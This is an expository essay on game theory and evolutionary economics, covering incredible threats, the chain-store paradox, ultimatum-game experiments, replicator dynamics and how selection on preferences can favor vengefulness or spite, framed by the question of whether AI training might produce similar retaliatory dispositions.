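# How evolution and AI training can select for retaliation that a step-by-step optimizer would not carry out

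## Threats a rational player would not carry out

In game theory, an incredible threat is one that its maker would be worse off carrying out than dropping once the moment comes. A shop that vows to sell at a loss until a new competitor leaves town makes such a threat, and so does a negotiator who swears to walk away from a deal that is still better than no deal. A player who chooses each act by its consequences will back down when someone defies the threat, and others who foresee this will ignore it. Yet people do retaliate when it leaves them worse off, sometimes against strangers they will not meet again. One explanation is that evolution selects whole strategies and preferences by their results over many encounters, rather than optimizing each act, and an agent that really will retaliate may get better treatment than one that will not. Training also shapes the behavior of AI systems by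 its results, so it might conceivably produce the same tendency in them. One small game is enough to introduce most of the game theory needed to assess whether it could.

### The ten-unit game

Two players have ten units of money to divide, and they meet only once. The proposer moves first. She can offer a 5/5 split, which the responder always accepts, or she can keep 8 and offer 2. If she offers 2, the responder may accept, or he may reject, in which case both get 0. (In the full ultimatum game, of which this is a cut-down version, the proposer can name any division she likes.)

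A strategy in game theory is a complete plan that covers even situations that never come up. The responder therefore has a strategy before he sees any offer, either "accept 2 if she offers it" or "reject 2 if she offers it". The table gives the proposer's payoff first.

| | Responder would accept 2 | Responder would reject 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Proposer offers 2 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

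Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works toward the first. A responder who receives a low offer gets 2 if he accepts and 0 if he rejects, so he accepts. The proposer can foresee this, so she offers 2 and keeps 8, which is more than the 5 she would get from an even split.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only his or her own. In another equilibrium, the responder plans to reject 2 and the proposer offers 5. She cannot gain by offering 2, because he would reject it and leave her with 0. He cannot gain by changing his plan for a low offer, because she offers 5 and he never has to carry it out. Rejection does not have to be certain. If he would reject a low offer with probability q, making one brings her 8 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than 5 when q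 is above 3/8.

Most game theorists find the second equilibrium suspect because the responder would have no reason to carry out his plan. If the proposer did offer 2, perhaps by mistake, the responder would still be choosing between 2 and 0. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test to rule out equilibria of this kind, according to Econlib's biography of him. His test, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires every player's choice to be best at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. When everyone expects 5/5, a low offer is off-path, meaning that it does not arise while the players follow their current strategies. A Nash equilibrium can include a plan to reject such an offer, but a subgame perfect equilibrium cannot, because rejecting would leave the responder with 2 units less than accepting.

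### The chain-store paradox

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) showed that, on standard assumptions, playing repeatedly does not solve this problem. Even a responder who faces a long line of proposers cannot deter later low offers by rejecting the first few.

In his story, a chain store has branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain decides whether to fight, for example with ruinous price cuts, or give way. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assign simple payoffs to these outcomes. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets *a*, which is greater than 1. If the rival enters and the chain gives way, the rival gets *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the chain gets 0. If the chain fights, the rival gets *b* − 1, which is a loss, and the chain gets −1. With a single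 town, this game has the same structure as the ten-unit game, with the rival as proposer and the chain as responder, and it has the same two equilibria.

With many towns, backward induction starts in the last one. There the chain has no later rival to deter, so the rival enters and the chain gives way. A fight in the next-to-last town would therefore gain the chain nothing, since it can't change what happens in the last, and the chain gives way there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a rival who had watched the chain fight every entrant so far would still have to expect it to give way. Hardly anyone would rely on that reasoning to open a shop, which is why Selten called the result a paradox.

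The two papers of 1982 resolve it in nearly the same way. Selten's argument assumes that everyone knows the chain's payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson relax this assumption by supposing that the rivals see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to yielding because it gets 0 from fighting and −1 from yielding. A "weak" chain has the ordinary payoffs. Each rival revises its estimate of that chance after seeing what happened in earlier towns.

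A weak chain now has a reason to fight. The first time it gives way, it proves that it is weak, and every later rival enters. Fighting costs 1 today, but it leaves rivals unsure whether the chain is weak. That keeps later rivals away, and the chain earns *a* for each one that stays out. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson derive, a rival with *n* towns left, including its own, stays out whenever the probability that the chain is strong exceeds *b* to the power *n*. This threshold falls quickly as *n* grows. With *b* at one half and ten towns left, it is 1 in 1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong is enough to keep the rival out.

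Weak and strong chains start to behave differently near the end of the game. If b is again one half and the initial suspicion is 1/10, rivals stay out until three towns remain. The suspicion needed to keep a rival out then rises to 1/8, so the next rival enters. A weak chain now fights with probability 1/3. If the rivals see a fight, they raise their estimate that the chain is strong from 1/10 to 1/4, because strong chains that fight make up a tenth of all cases and weak chains that fight make up three tenths. The rival in the second-to-last town is then indifferent between entering and staying out. In the last town, a weak chain always gives way, while a strong one still fights.

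Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from a different kind of doubt. In their model, a profit-maximizing established firm always does better in a given market by sharing it than by fighting, but its rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule such as "always fight". As that chance approaches zero, the threat keeps much of its deterrent power, while fights become extremely rare.

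The mechanism works only if future encounters matter enough to the player. In both models, a reputation is worth more when there are more chances left to use it, and Kreps and Wilson show that a weak chain gives way at the first challenge if it discounts later profits heavily enough.

### Bluffers and committed types

The weak chain is a bluffer that fights only while fighting increases its total payoff over the rest of the game. The strong chain is a committed type, an agent that will carry out its threat even when doing so doesn't benefit it. For most of the game an observer could not tell them apart, because they do the same thing in the same towns. Once retaliation has no future benefit, only the strong chain still fights.

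Ordinary self-interest fully explains the bluffer but not the committed type, which both papers assume, one as a firm with unusual payoffs and the other as a firm that follows a rule. For the bluff to work, rivals only have to suspect that committed types exist, or even suspect that other rivals suspect it (a refinement that Kreps and Wilson credit to Milgrom). If the suspicion is exactly zero and this is common knowledge, Selten's unraveling returns. Still, it would be strange for the suspicion to last forever if nobody ever turned out to be committed, which raises the question of where committed types might come from.

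The ten-unit game isolates this question because the players meet only once, so a bluff cannot benefit the responder in later rounds. A bluffing responder can announce that he will reject 2 but accepts it when the offer comes, whereas a committed responder rejects it, even if he understands how much money he is giving up. If he values denying the proposer her 8 more than he values 2 units for himself, rejection is the best choice by his own preferences. His threat is then credible, and a proposer who knows those preferences will work backward through the game and offer 5. Carrying out the threat would still lose him money, since he would end up with 0 instead of 2.

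Whether it is better to reject low offers depends on when the choice is assessed. Before any offer is made, if proposers can tell what sort of responder they are facing, a responder who would reject a low offer can expect 5 and one who would accept it can expect 2. Once a low offer has been made, rejecting it brings 0 and accepting it brings 2. Economists call these the ex ante and ex post views. The ex ante view assesses a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, while the ex post view assesses a single act. A disposition can be worth having even though every act that expresses it is a mistake in material terms, provided that others respond to the disposition often enough and the responder has to act on it rarely enough.

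### What people do with low offers

When people play the ultimatum game for real money, responders do turn money down. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first such experiment in 1982, with sums between 4 and 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7 percent of the sum on average, and one responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4.

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004), a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, found that proposers offer about 40 percent of the sum on average and that responders reject about 16 percent of offers. The 16 percent covers all offers, including the many that were close to an even split. Rejections become more common as the offered share falls, so the rate for an offer of 2 out of 10 is presumably higher. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, reports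 that nobody in either of two groups of responders accepted an offer of zero, and that almost half of one group, Kenyan farmers, rejected an offer of 30 percent.

In the 2003 working version of the meta-analysis (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen), the median sum was 10 dollars, so refusing a fifth of it typically costs a responder two dollars. Larger sums reduce rejections only slightly. Making the sum 48 percent larger reduces rejections about as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. Responders seem to care a good deal about how their part compares with the proposer's. Rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher where responders had to state in advance the lowest offer they would take than where they reacted to an actual offer. Planning a rejection is apparently easier than carrying one out, which hints that some subjects may be inclined to bluff. Results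 also vary from place to place, with average offers of 26 percent in one Peruvian study and 51 percent in one Japanese study.

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that responders reject the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. A dislike of unequal outcomes alone would not produce this pattern. The pattern fits better with vengefulness, a motive to harm someone who has wronged you, at a loss to yourself and without expecting a later gain.

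Reputation does not easily explain these results. Three quarters of the results in the meta-analysis come from a first or only round, and subjects who played again typically faced a different stranger. Some may have applied habits from daily life, where people do meet again. Either way, responders playing for real money often do what backward induction rules out.

### Material payoff and evolutionary stability

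Whether evolution could produce such responders depends on their material payoff, which can differ from what they want. The material payoff is offspring in biology, money in a market, reward in training, or adoption where people copy or choose among alternatives. A responder who enjoys punishing a greedy proposer may be content with the outcome, but his material payoff is 0.

Replicator dynamics are the standard equations for how material payoffs change a population. Each strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

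rate of change of a share = share × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff)

Suppose that half of all proposers offer 5 and half offer 2, regardless of whom they face, and that half of all responders reject low offers. A responder who accepts everything earns 3.5 on average, one who rejects low offers earns 2.5, and the average across all responders is 3. The rejecters earn half a unit less than the average, so their share shrinks. Strategies that earn less become rarer without anyone reasoning about subgames or deciding anything.

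A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. The alternative must do worse against the common strategy than the common strategy does against itself. If the two do equally well there, the alternative must do worse against itself than the common strategy does against it. When players in the ten-unit game are assigned roles by chance, "offer 2, accept 2" is stable because any deviation immediately earns less. "Offer 5, reject 2" is not quite stable. A player that offers 5 but would accept 2 earns the same as everyone else as long as nobody makes a low offer, so selection neither removes this alternative nor helps it spread.

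## How punishment can survive selection without being rewarded

Selection can act on a response only when something triggers it. In an ultimatum game where every proposer offers 5, a plan to reject 2 never lowers a responder's payoff, so it can persist even though nothing rewards it. This is the weakest of the ways evolution might produce agents who retaliate at a loss. It doesn't require responders to have a reputation or to benefit from being feared, but it works only while low offers are very rare.

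### Replicator equations for the ten-unit game

Suppose that proposers and responders form two large populations and meet at random. Let x be the share of proposers who offer 5, and y the share of responders who reject 2. A fair proposer always earns 5 and a greedy one earns 8(1 − y) on average, so the fair proposer is ahead by 8y − 3. When a population contains only two strategies, the amount by which one exceeds the average is its lead over the other times the other's share. The replicator equation for fair proposers is then

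dx/dt = x(1 − x)(8y − 3)

A rejecter loses 2 whenever he meets a greedy proposer, which happens with probability 1 − x, so the share of rejecters changes at the rate

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The right-hand side is never positive, so selection alone can only reduce the share of rejecters or leave it unchanged. When x = 1, both rates are zero for any value of y, so the population does not change. But the fair outcome can last only if y is at least 3/8, the same threshold as in a single encounter. If y is lower, the first few greedy newcomers earn more than 5 and spread.

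Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, analyze a two-offer game with the same structure and slightly different payoffs. They show that a population near one of these fair resting points, other than the one exactly at the threshold, stays near it but does not tend to return to the same point after a disturbance. The backward-induction outcome is the only one to which nearby populations fully return.

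### A race between two populations

A mixed population settles on the fair outcome only if the greedy proposers die out before y, the share of responders who reject low offers, falls to 3/8. While y is above 3/8, fair proposers earn more than greedy ones and become more common. But rejecting a low offer costs the responder money, so y keeps falling as long as some greedy proposers remain. Once y drops below 3/8, greedy proposers earn more than fair ones.

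The winner can be worked out exactly. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves a relation between x and y, whose solution is that the quantity

x / (y^1.5 × (1 − y)^2.5)

stays constant along any path. Take a population that starts with 80 percent fair proposers and 60 percent rejecters. The quantity is then about 17.0, and when x reaches 1 it can still be 17.0 only if y is about 0.53. The population ends with every proposer fair and about 53 percent of responders ready to reject a low offer that no longer comes.

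If 60 percent of responders are still rejecters at the start but only half the proposers are fair, the quantity is about 10.6. Fair proposers increase until y has fallen to 3/8, when they make up about 75 percent of proposers. They then decline, slowly at first, until every proposer offers 2 and every responder accepts it. Someone who observed the population just before the peak would see that about three-quarters of proposers were fair and that their share was still rising. With 60 percent rejecters at the start, a starting share of about 66 percent fair proposers separates the two outcomes.

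### How drift undoes the threat

Even the population that wins the race can gradually lose its rejecters. Suppose that 1 percent of its proposers try a low offer. With 53 percent of responders rejecting, these low offerers earn less than 4 on average and soon die out, but first they reduce the share of rejecters by about 0.4 percentage points. Selection never restores that loss. About nineteen such episodes, each harmless on its own, would bring the share of rejecters down to 3/8.

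Chance can do the same without any low offers. The equations describe populations so large that luck averages out, but in a finite population some responders will leave more descendants or imitators than others by luck. While all offers are fair, rejecters and accepters earn the same, so y is as likely to rise as to fall, like a gambler's stake in a fair game. Starting from 53 percent, and with no new strategies appearing, y will reach 37.5 percent before it reaches 100 percent about three times in four. If it does reach 100 percent, mutation will sooner or later bring accepters back, and y will drift again.

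Once y is below 3/8, the next greedy proposer prospers. Responders then face low offers and lose by rejecting them, so y falls further and greedy proposers do even better. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 2002) illustrates this sequence with a game of this form. The population has no comparable way back, because a rare rejecter among greedy proposers loses 2 at every meeting.

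### Noise that keeps the threat alive

Random change can also favor the rejecters. Gale and colleagues model agents who learn many different games and sometimes adopt a habit that belongs to another game. In the two-offer case, this pulls each population toward an even split between its two strategies. For responders, the extra term is δ(½ − y), where δ measures how noisy they are. Proposers have a similar term with their own noise level.

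Noise among proposers hurts the rejecters, since it keeps producing a few low offers. Noise among responders pulls y toward one half, which is above the 3/8 that fairness needs. If the responders' noise is strong enough relative to the proposers', the population settles near the fair outcome and returns there after small disturbances. Only the ratio of the two matters, as long as both are small. In the game that Gale and colleagues analyze, this requires responders to be at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. In the ten-unit game the threshold is 4 + √15, or about 7.9, and with responders ten times as noisy, about 47 percent of them would reject a low offer.

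Gale and colleagues also simulated a fuller ultimatum game, in which proposers could offer any whole number from 1 to 40 out of a total of 40 and each responder had a minimum acceptable offer. They started with every strategy equally common. The usual offer settled at 7 when both populations were equally noisy, and at 9, a little over 20 percent of the total, when responders were ten times noisier. The usual offer was only 2 or 3 when proposers were ten times noisier, and 1, the backward-induction offer, when they were a hundred times noisier. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* links small games to the full game by finding a separate embedded two-offer game for each imperfect equilibrium, and warns against applying results from a single small game to the full one without that link.

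Near the backward-induction outcome, a responder has very little at stake, while a proposer who misjudges an offer can lose most of the total. If people are careless about choices that hardly matter, responders will make more errors than proposers. When Gale and colleagues let noise depend on the stakes in this way and started from an even mix of strategies, the usual offer was 9 in all sixteen parameter settings they report.

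Their model also correctly predicts behavior in the "best shot" game, where a public good needs only one contributor and the player who moves first can leave the contribution to the other. In their simplified version, the second player's threat to refuse would work only if about 89 percent of second players were ready to carry it out. Noise that pushes second players toward an even split between refusing and contributing cannot sustain so high a share. The model therefore predicts the subgame perfect outcome, in which the second player contributes, and this is roughly what Prasnikar and Roth had found in the laboratory. Anyone who attributes behavior in both games to a general taste for fairness would have to explain why that taste matters in one and hardly at all in the other.

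Gale and colleagues stress that the exact offer means little. The final offer falls if confused responders tend toward very low demands and rises if they tend toward somewhat higher ones. In their two-offer game, raising the greedy proposer's payoff from 3 to 5 would remove the fair outcome, because rejection by half of the responders would no longer deter him.

### A hundred players under weak selection

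Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, get fair behavior without assuming that responders are noisier. They simulate 100 individuals, each with an offer as proposer and a minimum demand as responder, both between 0 and 1. In each generation, everyone plays everyone else in both roles. Then one individual, chosen at random, dies, and another reproduces with probability proportional to exp(wπ), where π is its average payoff and w is the strength of selection. The offspring usually inherits its parent's strategy, but with probability u it gets a new offer and a new demand, drawn at random from the whole range.

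When selection is strong, offers and demands fall toward zero. When it is very weak, both average about 50 percent because payoffs hardly matter. At intermediate strengths, for a range of mutation rates, offers average between 30 and 50 percent and demands between 20 and 35 percent. According to Rand and colleagues, experimental results fall within these ranges.

One explanation for the positive demands compares strategies two at a time, as happens when mutations are rare. Suppose one player offers and demands 30 percent while another offers and demands 25. The fairer player's offer is accepted, so she keeps 70 and the other gets 30. The less fair player's offer is rejected, and both get nothing. The fairer strategy comes out ahead even though rejecting 25 lowered its own payoff, because the other player lost 75. Against a random opponent, offering and demanding one third is the best compromise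 between beating many rivals and beating them by a wide margin. This mechanism differs from drift and is closer to spite. A third strategy can easily undercut it, since a player who offered 30 but accepted anything would earn more than the one who rejects.

Rand and colleagues also surveyed 140 online participants, who played for 40 cents. They used difficulty in telling which people around you are successful as a stand-in for weak selection. Participants who reported more difficulty made higher offers and demands, as the model predicts. This is weak evidence, because it is a correlation with the answer to a single survey question.

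### Where the mutations point

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that biased mutation drives the results of both models. A mutant demand drawn evenly from 0 to 1 averages one half, whatever the parent's demand was. Selection pushes demands toward zero, so most mutations push them back up. More mutation relative to selection therefore raises the average demand, but this reflects the midpoint of the permitted range more than any advantage of fairness. The pull toward one half in the two-offer game similarly comes from giving each of two listed strategies the same chance.

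In the working version of their paper, Akdeniz and van Veelen reran both models with local mutation. In their version of the model by Rand and colleagues, a mutant differs from its parent by at most 0.1, which removes most of the bias. Average offers and demands dropped substantially. Some effect remained, because a proposer loses far more by offering slightly too little than a responder loses by demanding slightly too much, so proposers leave a safety margin. Matching the levels seen in experiments then required much weaker selection or, in the model by Gale and colleagues, much higher mutation rates. Rand and colleagues had also tried local mutation and called the results qualitatively similar. That may be true of the direction of the effect, but the comparison with experiments depends on its size.

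Simulations with very weak selection also fail to match some human data. When mutation is also rare, nearly everyone in a simulated population behaves alike at any given time, but their shared behavior drifts over the full range of strategies. Experiments show much more variation within populations and much less between them. Offers and demands also become almost unrelated in the simulations, whereas in cross-cultural studies people's offers are somewhat related to what local responders will accept.

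The most damaging evidence against the idea that rejecting an offer only ever lowers fitness comes from responders' demands, meaning the smallest offers they will accept. If the idea were right, a lower demand would always do at least as well as a higher one. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that zero should then be the most common demand and that each higher level should be rarer than the one below. But when they pooled eight experiments that recorded responders' demands, they found fewer demands below 25 percent of the sum than between 25 and 50 percent.

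Those experiments asked for responses in advance, which is associated with higher rejection rates, so responders might not have acted on some of their stated demands. But a second pool of data, from studies in which responders faced actual offers, supports the same conclusion. Someone who cares only about money and makes mistakes should accept an offer of zero about half the time, since nothing is at stake, and should accept any positive offer more often than not. Responders accepted zero significantly less than half the time, and they rejected a range of low positive offers more often than they accepted them.

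The two sides disagree about what one of the models predicts. Rand and colleagues report that, under moderate selection, the most common strategy in their simulations has a demand well above zero, which they offer as an answer to the objection that random mutation merely raises the average. Akdeniz and van Veelen maintain that in that model too, the higher the demand, the rarer it is, starting from zero. This disagreement weakens Akdeniz and van Veelen's claim to have ruled out every model without a benefit to rejecting, but the results still depend on how mutation works, and the mismatches under weak selection remain. Akdeniz and van Veelen see more promise in models where being known to reject brings better offers.

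### When evolution does select backward induction

Hart analyzes a broad class of games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Each decision point has its own population, and each individual has one fixed action. In every period, one member of each population may switch to an action that currently earns more, or mutate to a random action. Hart proves that if a game has only one backward-induction equilibrium, as almost all games of this kind do, then as mutation becomes rare and populations become large, that equilibrium is the only outcome that still occurs a non-negligible share of the time.

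Two-move games like the ten-unit game do not need the large populations, because drift followed by selection is enough. In longer games, behavior at several unreached decision points can drift at once. In Hart's three-player example, when play reaches the second player, selection may favor the wrong action there because the third population's behavior has drifted. Small populations can spend a lasting share of their time in such states. The original proof also required that the expected number of mutations per generation not shrink to zero as the populations grew. *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* (Gorodeisky, 2006) later removed this condition.

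The apparent conflict with the finding that noise can protect a threat indefinitely comes largely from how selection treats small losses. In the replicator equations, the pressure on rejecters is proportional to the share of greedy proposers, so it almost vanishes when low offers are rare, and a little noise can offset it. In Hart's model, a responder who can do better may switch with a probability that does not depend on how much he would gain, so a single greedy proposer is enough for selection to act against rejecters at full speed. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that their result would fail if responders all switched at once for an arbitrarily small gain. They also expect backward induction to win in the "ultralong run", when rare shocks have had time to move populations from one equilibrium to another, but they doubt that this would happen soon enough to matter for experiments.

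### What drift can and cannot explain

Drift can explain why a population might keep a custom of refusing bad deals long after it stopped serving any purpose, but not how the custom became common. In the noisy simulations by Gale and colleagues, if all responders began by demanding 3 units out of 40, the usual offer ended at 3, and only populations that began with high demands ended with high offers. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring high demands from everyday bargaining, where turning down a poor offer may be rewarded because it protects a reputation or leaves time to look for a better one.

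The protection also depends on how often people test the threat. If 5 percent of proposers make low offers, a rejecter in the ten-unit game earns 4.75 on average and an accepter earns 4.85. That 2 percent disadvantage is small, but selection acts on it in every generation. Real responders do receive low offers and reject many of them.

Drift also does not favor retaliation in particular. If a population never sees a low offer, selection puts no more pressure on a forgiving response than on a vengeful one. The same is true of a machine-learning system whose training never produces the relevant situation. Drift can leave a mixture of responses to a provocation that has never occurred, but if most agents retaliate when it first occurs, the explanation has to include something that made retaliation advantageous.

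## How selection on preferences can favor vengefulness or spite

Retaliation can be an advantage if other people know about it beforehand and treat the retaliator better because of it. To model this, economists let selection act on what people want rather than directly on what they do. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this method, called the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the underlying idea back at least to 1960, when the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the value of a decision rule as a commitment.

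### From preferences to payoffs and back

Models of this kind repeat a cycle of four steps:

1. Each player has preferences, which may differ from his or her material payoff.
2. Players meet and learn each other's preferences. Each then chooses the best action by his or her own preferences, given what the other will do.
3. These actions determine the material payoffs.
4. Players with higher material payoffs leave more descendants or imitators, who have the same preferences.

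The players in step 2 are as rational as those in backward induction, but they may want something other than money.

In the ten-unit game, suppose that some responders get a satisfaction worth 3 units from turning down an offer of 2. A proposer who knows this offers them 5 and everyone else 2. In material terms, responders with the taste for rejection earn 5 and the others earn 2, so if y is the share of responders with the taste, the replicator equation is

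dy/dt = 3y(1 − y)

and the taste spreads until everyone has it. When proposers could not adjust their offers to the person in front of them, rejecters could at best break even. Now they are 3 units ahead, although acting on the taste still costs 2 units every time. Occasional mistakes do not change this much. If proposers slipped one time in ten and made a low offer to a known rejecter, he would still average 4.5.

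This is one possible origin of the committed types that the 1982 reputation models had to assume. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) applies the same reasoning to harm in general. Retaliating cannot undo the damage, but Güth shows that mutants with an incentive to respond in kind can reproduce more successfully.

### Spite between two sellers

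In the ten-unit game, the taste for rejection either changes the offer or does nothing. Many conflicts have a more gradual form, in which each side chooses how hard to push. Helmut Bester and Werner Güth studied a simple game of this type in 1998, and Alex Possajennikov extended their analysis in 2000 to cover spite. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, call it the externality game. Each of two players chooses a number a, and player i's material payoff is

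a_i(κa_j + m − a_i)

Here m is positive, and κ measures how much each player's action helps the other, or hurts the other if κ is negative. With κ = −1 and m = 1, the formula describes two sellers who each bring a quantity to the same market, where the price is 1 minus the total quantity.

A player's preferences are his own payoff plus α times the other's payoff. A positive α is altruism and a negative α is spite, a motive to lower another's payoff for its own sake. Maximizing this sum gives player i's best action:

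a_i = [m + κ(1 + α_i)a_j] / 2

Two selfish sellers, with α = 0, each bring 1/3 to market and earn 1/9, or about 0.111. Suppose one has α = −1/3 instead and the other knows it. The spiteful seller cuts his quantity less when the other sells more, so he brings 0.4. The selfish seller does best to cut her quantity to 0.3. The spiteful seller then earns 0.12 and the selfish seller earns 0.09. If both are spiteful, each brings 0.375 and earns about 0.094. The table gives the payoff of the player named on the left.

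| | Against a selfish player | Against a spiteful player |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0) | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| Spiteful (α = −1/3) | 0.120 | 0.094 |

The spiteful type earns more than the selfish type against either opponent, so it takes over. But a population in which everyone is spiteful earns about 16 percent less than one in which everyone is selfish. This is a prisoner's dilemma, except that selection, rather than the players' choices, determines which of the two rows prevails.

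Too much spite can lower a seller's profit. A seller with α = −1 cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. Against a selfish rival he brings 1/2 and earns 0.125, more than the 0.12 a moderately spiteful seller would earn. But he earns only 0.083 against a moderately spiteful rival, and two sellers with α = −1 produce so much that both earn nothing.

### Where the stable level of spite comes from

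The stable weight follows from comparing two ways of thinking about one's own action. A player who anticipates the other's reaction knows that if she raises her action by one unit, he will change his by κ(1 + α)/2, where α is his weight on her payoff. His response changes her payoff by κa_i times that amount. A player who has weight α but ignores the reaction counts something else, the effect of her action on the other's payoff, which is ακa_j. When both have the same weight, they choose the same action, so these two terms are equal if

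α = κ(1 + α)/2, which gives α = κ/(2 − κ)

At this value, a player who only follows her feelings does just as well as one who foresees every reaction. Possajennikov proved that it is the only evolutionarily stable weight when the players know each other's weights and play rationally by their own preferences. With κ = −1 it is −1/3, as in the table. (If players cannot observe each other's preferences, only selfish ones are stable, as Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, shows.)

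The same formula favors altruism when κ is positive. With κ = 1/2, as when two partners' efforts make each other more productive, the stable weight is +1/3. Two selfish partners earn 0.444 each. A lone altruist who meets a selfish partner works harder, which leads the partner to work harder too, and the altruist earns 0.446. The selfish partner earns 0.465, but would earn 0.469 if it were also an altruist. Altruism therefore spreads for the same reason that spite did among the sellers, but here it raises each partner's payoff from 0.444 to 0.469 once both are altruists.

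A responder with this kind of spite would also reject a low offer in the ten-unit game. With α = −1/3, accepting 2 while the proposer keeps 8 is worth 2 − 8/3, which is less than zero. But unlike a vengeful responder, a spiteful one would reject the same split even if the proposer had no fairer option.

### Why small distortions pay

Heifetz and colleagues explain why this result is so common, beyond the examples of sellers and partners, by separating two effects of a distorted preference. The direct effect is that the player's action is no longer the best response to the other player's action, and the indirect effect is that the other player changes his action.

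In the sellers' game, a seller with α = −0.1 brings 0.355 instead of 0.333. If his selfish rival did not react, he would lose about 0.0005. But she cuts her quantity slightly, which gains him about 0.0038, roughly eight times as much. With α = −1/3, the loss is about 0.0044 and the gain about 0.0133, only three times as much. The ratio falls because a payoff curve is flat at its peak. A small step away from the peak loses very little, but the loss grows with the square of the step, while the gain from the rival's reaction grows roughly in proportion to the step.

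In a companion paper, Heifetz and colleagues show that in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player. The argument relies on players being able to vary their actions by small amounts. In the ten-unit game, a taste for rejection worth 0.1 units would change nothing, because the responder would still accept an offer of 2.

A state can be evolutionarily stable even if a population would never reach it. Their 2007 paper addresses this problem by proving that, under certain conditions on the game, a population that starts with every type in a range, in any proportions, ends up with a single type. The result holds for any process in which types with higher material payoffs grow faster, including biological reproduction, imitation and education.

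Selection can also favor a mistaken belief rather than a feeling about the other player. In the same game, Heifetz and colleagues consider selfish players who misjudge m, the basic return to their own action, and find that selection favors overconfidence. By their formula, the surviving type overestimates m by about 5 percent when κ is −1/2 and by about 9 percent when κ is 1/2. Like a spiteful seller, an overconfident one pushes harder than is good for him given what his rival is doing, but gains because the rival yields. Selection favors both traits because of how the rival responds, so a population's aggressive behavior is weak evidence about its motives.

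### When toughness makes others back down

Heifetz and colleagues also derive a rule for the direction of the distortion. Selection favors a trait when the product of three signs is positive: whether the other player's action helps or hurts you, whether raising your action leads him to raise or lower his, and whether the trait raises or lowers your action.

The rule is simpler for a concern for the other player's payoff. Such a concern raises your action if your action helps him and lowers it if it hurts him. In a symmetric game, your effect on him has the same sign as his effect on you, so the two signs cancel out. Selection then favors spite if the players' actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that a higher action by one leads the other to choose a lower one, and altruism if they are strategic complements, meaning that a higher action by one leads the other to choose a higher one.

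Whether selection favors spite depends on how players respond to each other's actions as well as on whether those actions do harm. In the externality game, a negative κ makes actions both harmful and substitutes, meaning that when one player does more, the other does less, and selection favors spite. In an arms race, each side's weapons also hurt the other, but when one side builds more, the other does too. A spiteful player would build more, face a better-armed opponent and lose by it. A player with some concern for the other side would build less, and the opponent would follow. By the rule of Heifetz and colleagues, selection favors restraint here.

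Possajennikov adds the complication that preferences can themselves affect whether actions are substitutes or complements. A sufficiently spiteful player may react to the other's action in the opposite direction from a selfish one. In the externality game this happens only when α is below −1, well beyond the stable level of spite whenever κ is above −2.

### The secret handshake

The results so far assume that a player's preferences are a weighted sum of the two payoffs. If selection can produce any preferences, an inefficient population becomes vulnerable to a trick that Arthur Robson described in 1990 and called the secret handshake.

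A few mutants who are indifferent between all outcomes would spread through the population of spiteful sellers, who earn 0.094 each. Since the mutants have no preference between actions, they can treat different sellers differently without being irrational. When a mutant meets a spiteful seller, it brings 0.375 to market, as a spiteful seller would, and both earn 0.094. When two mutants meet, each brings only 0.25 and earns 0.125, the most that two sellers can earn if they share equally. The mutants therefore never earn less than the spiteful sellers and sometimes earn more.

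Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalized this result in 2007. They considered games with a finite number of actions, where players observe each other's preferences and every possible preference can arise. In these games, a population can be stable only if its outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. This rules out the spiteful population. It also rules out the selfish one, because two selfish sellers each earn 0.111 when they could each earn 0.125.

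The objection is weaker when a threat succeeds. If a visible taste for rejection induces an offer of 5, nobody rejects anything and the players still share all ten units, so a secret handshake has no waste to eliminate. The efficiency result therefore counts against spite that people act on regularly, but it doesn't rule out vengefulness that deters so well that people rarely act on it.

### Players who ignore each other's preferences

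DiGiovanni and colleagues raise a second objection and then reply to both. A spiteful seller gains because her rival responds by bringing less, but a rival need not respond that way. Suppose one seller always brings 1/3. A spiteful seller who meets her brings 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 a selfish seller would have earned. The seller who always brings 1/3 earns 0.093, more than the 0.090 a selfish seller would have earned by adjusting to the spiteful one. Being known as someone who will not adjust protects her from exploitation.

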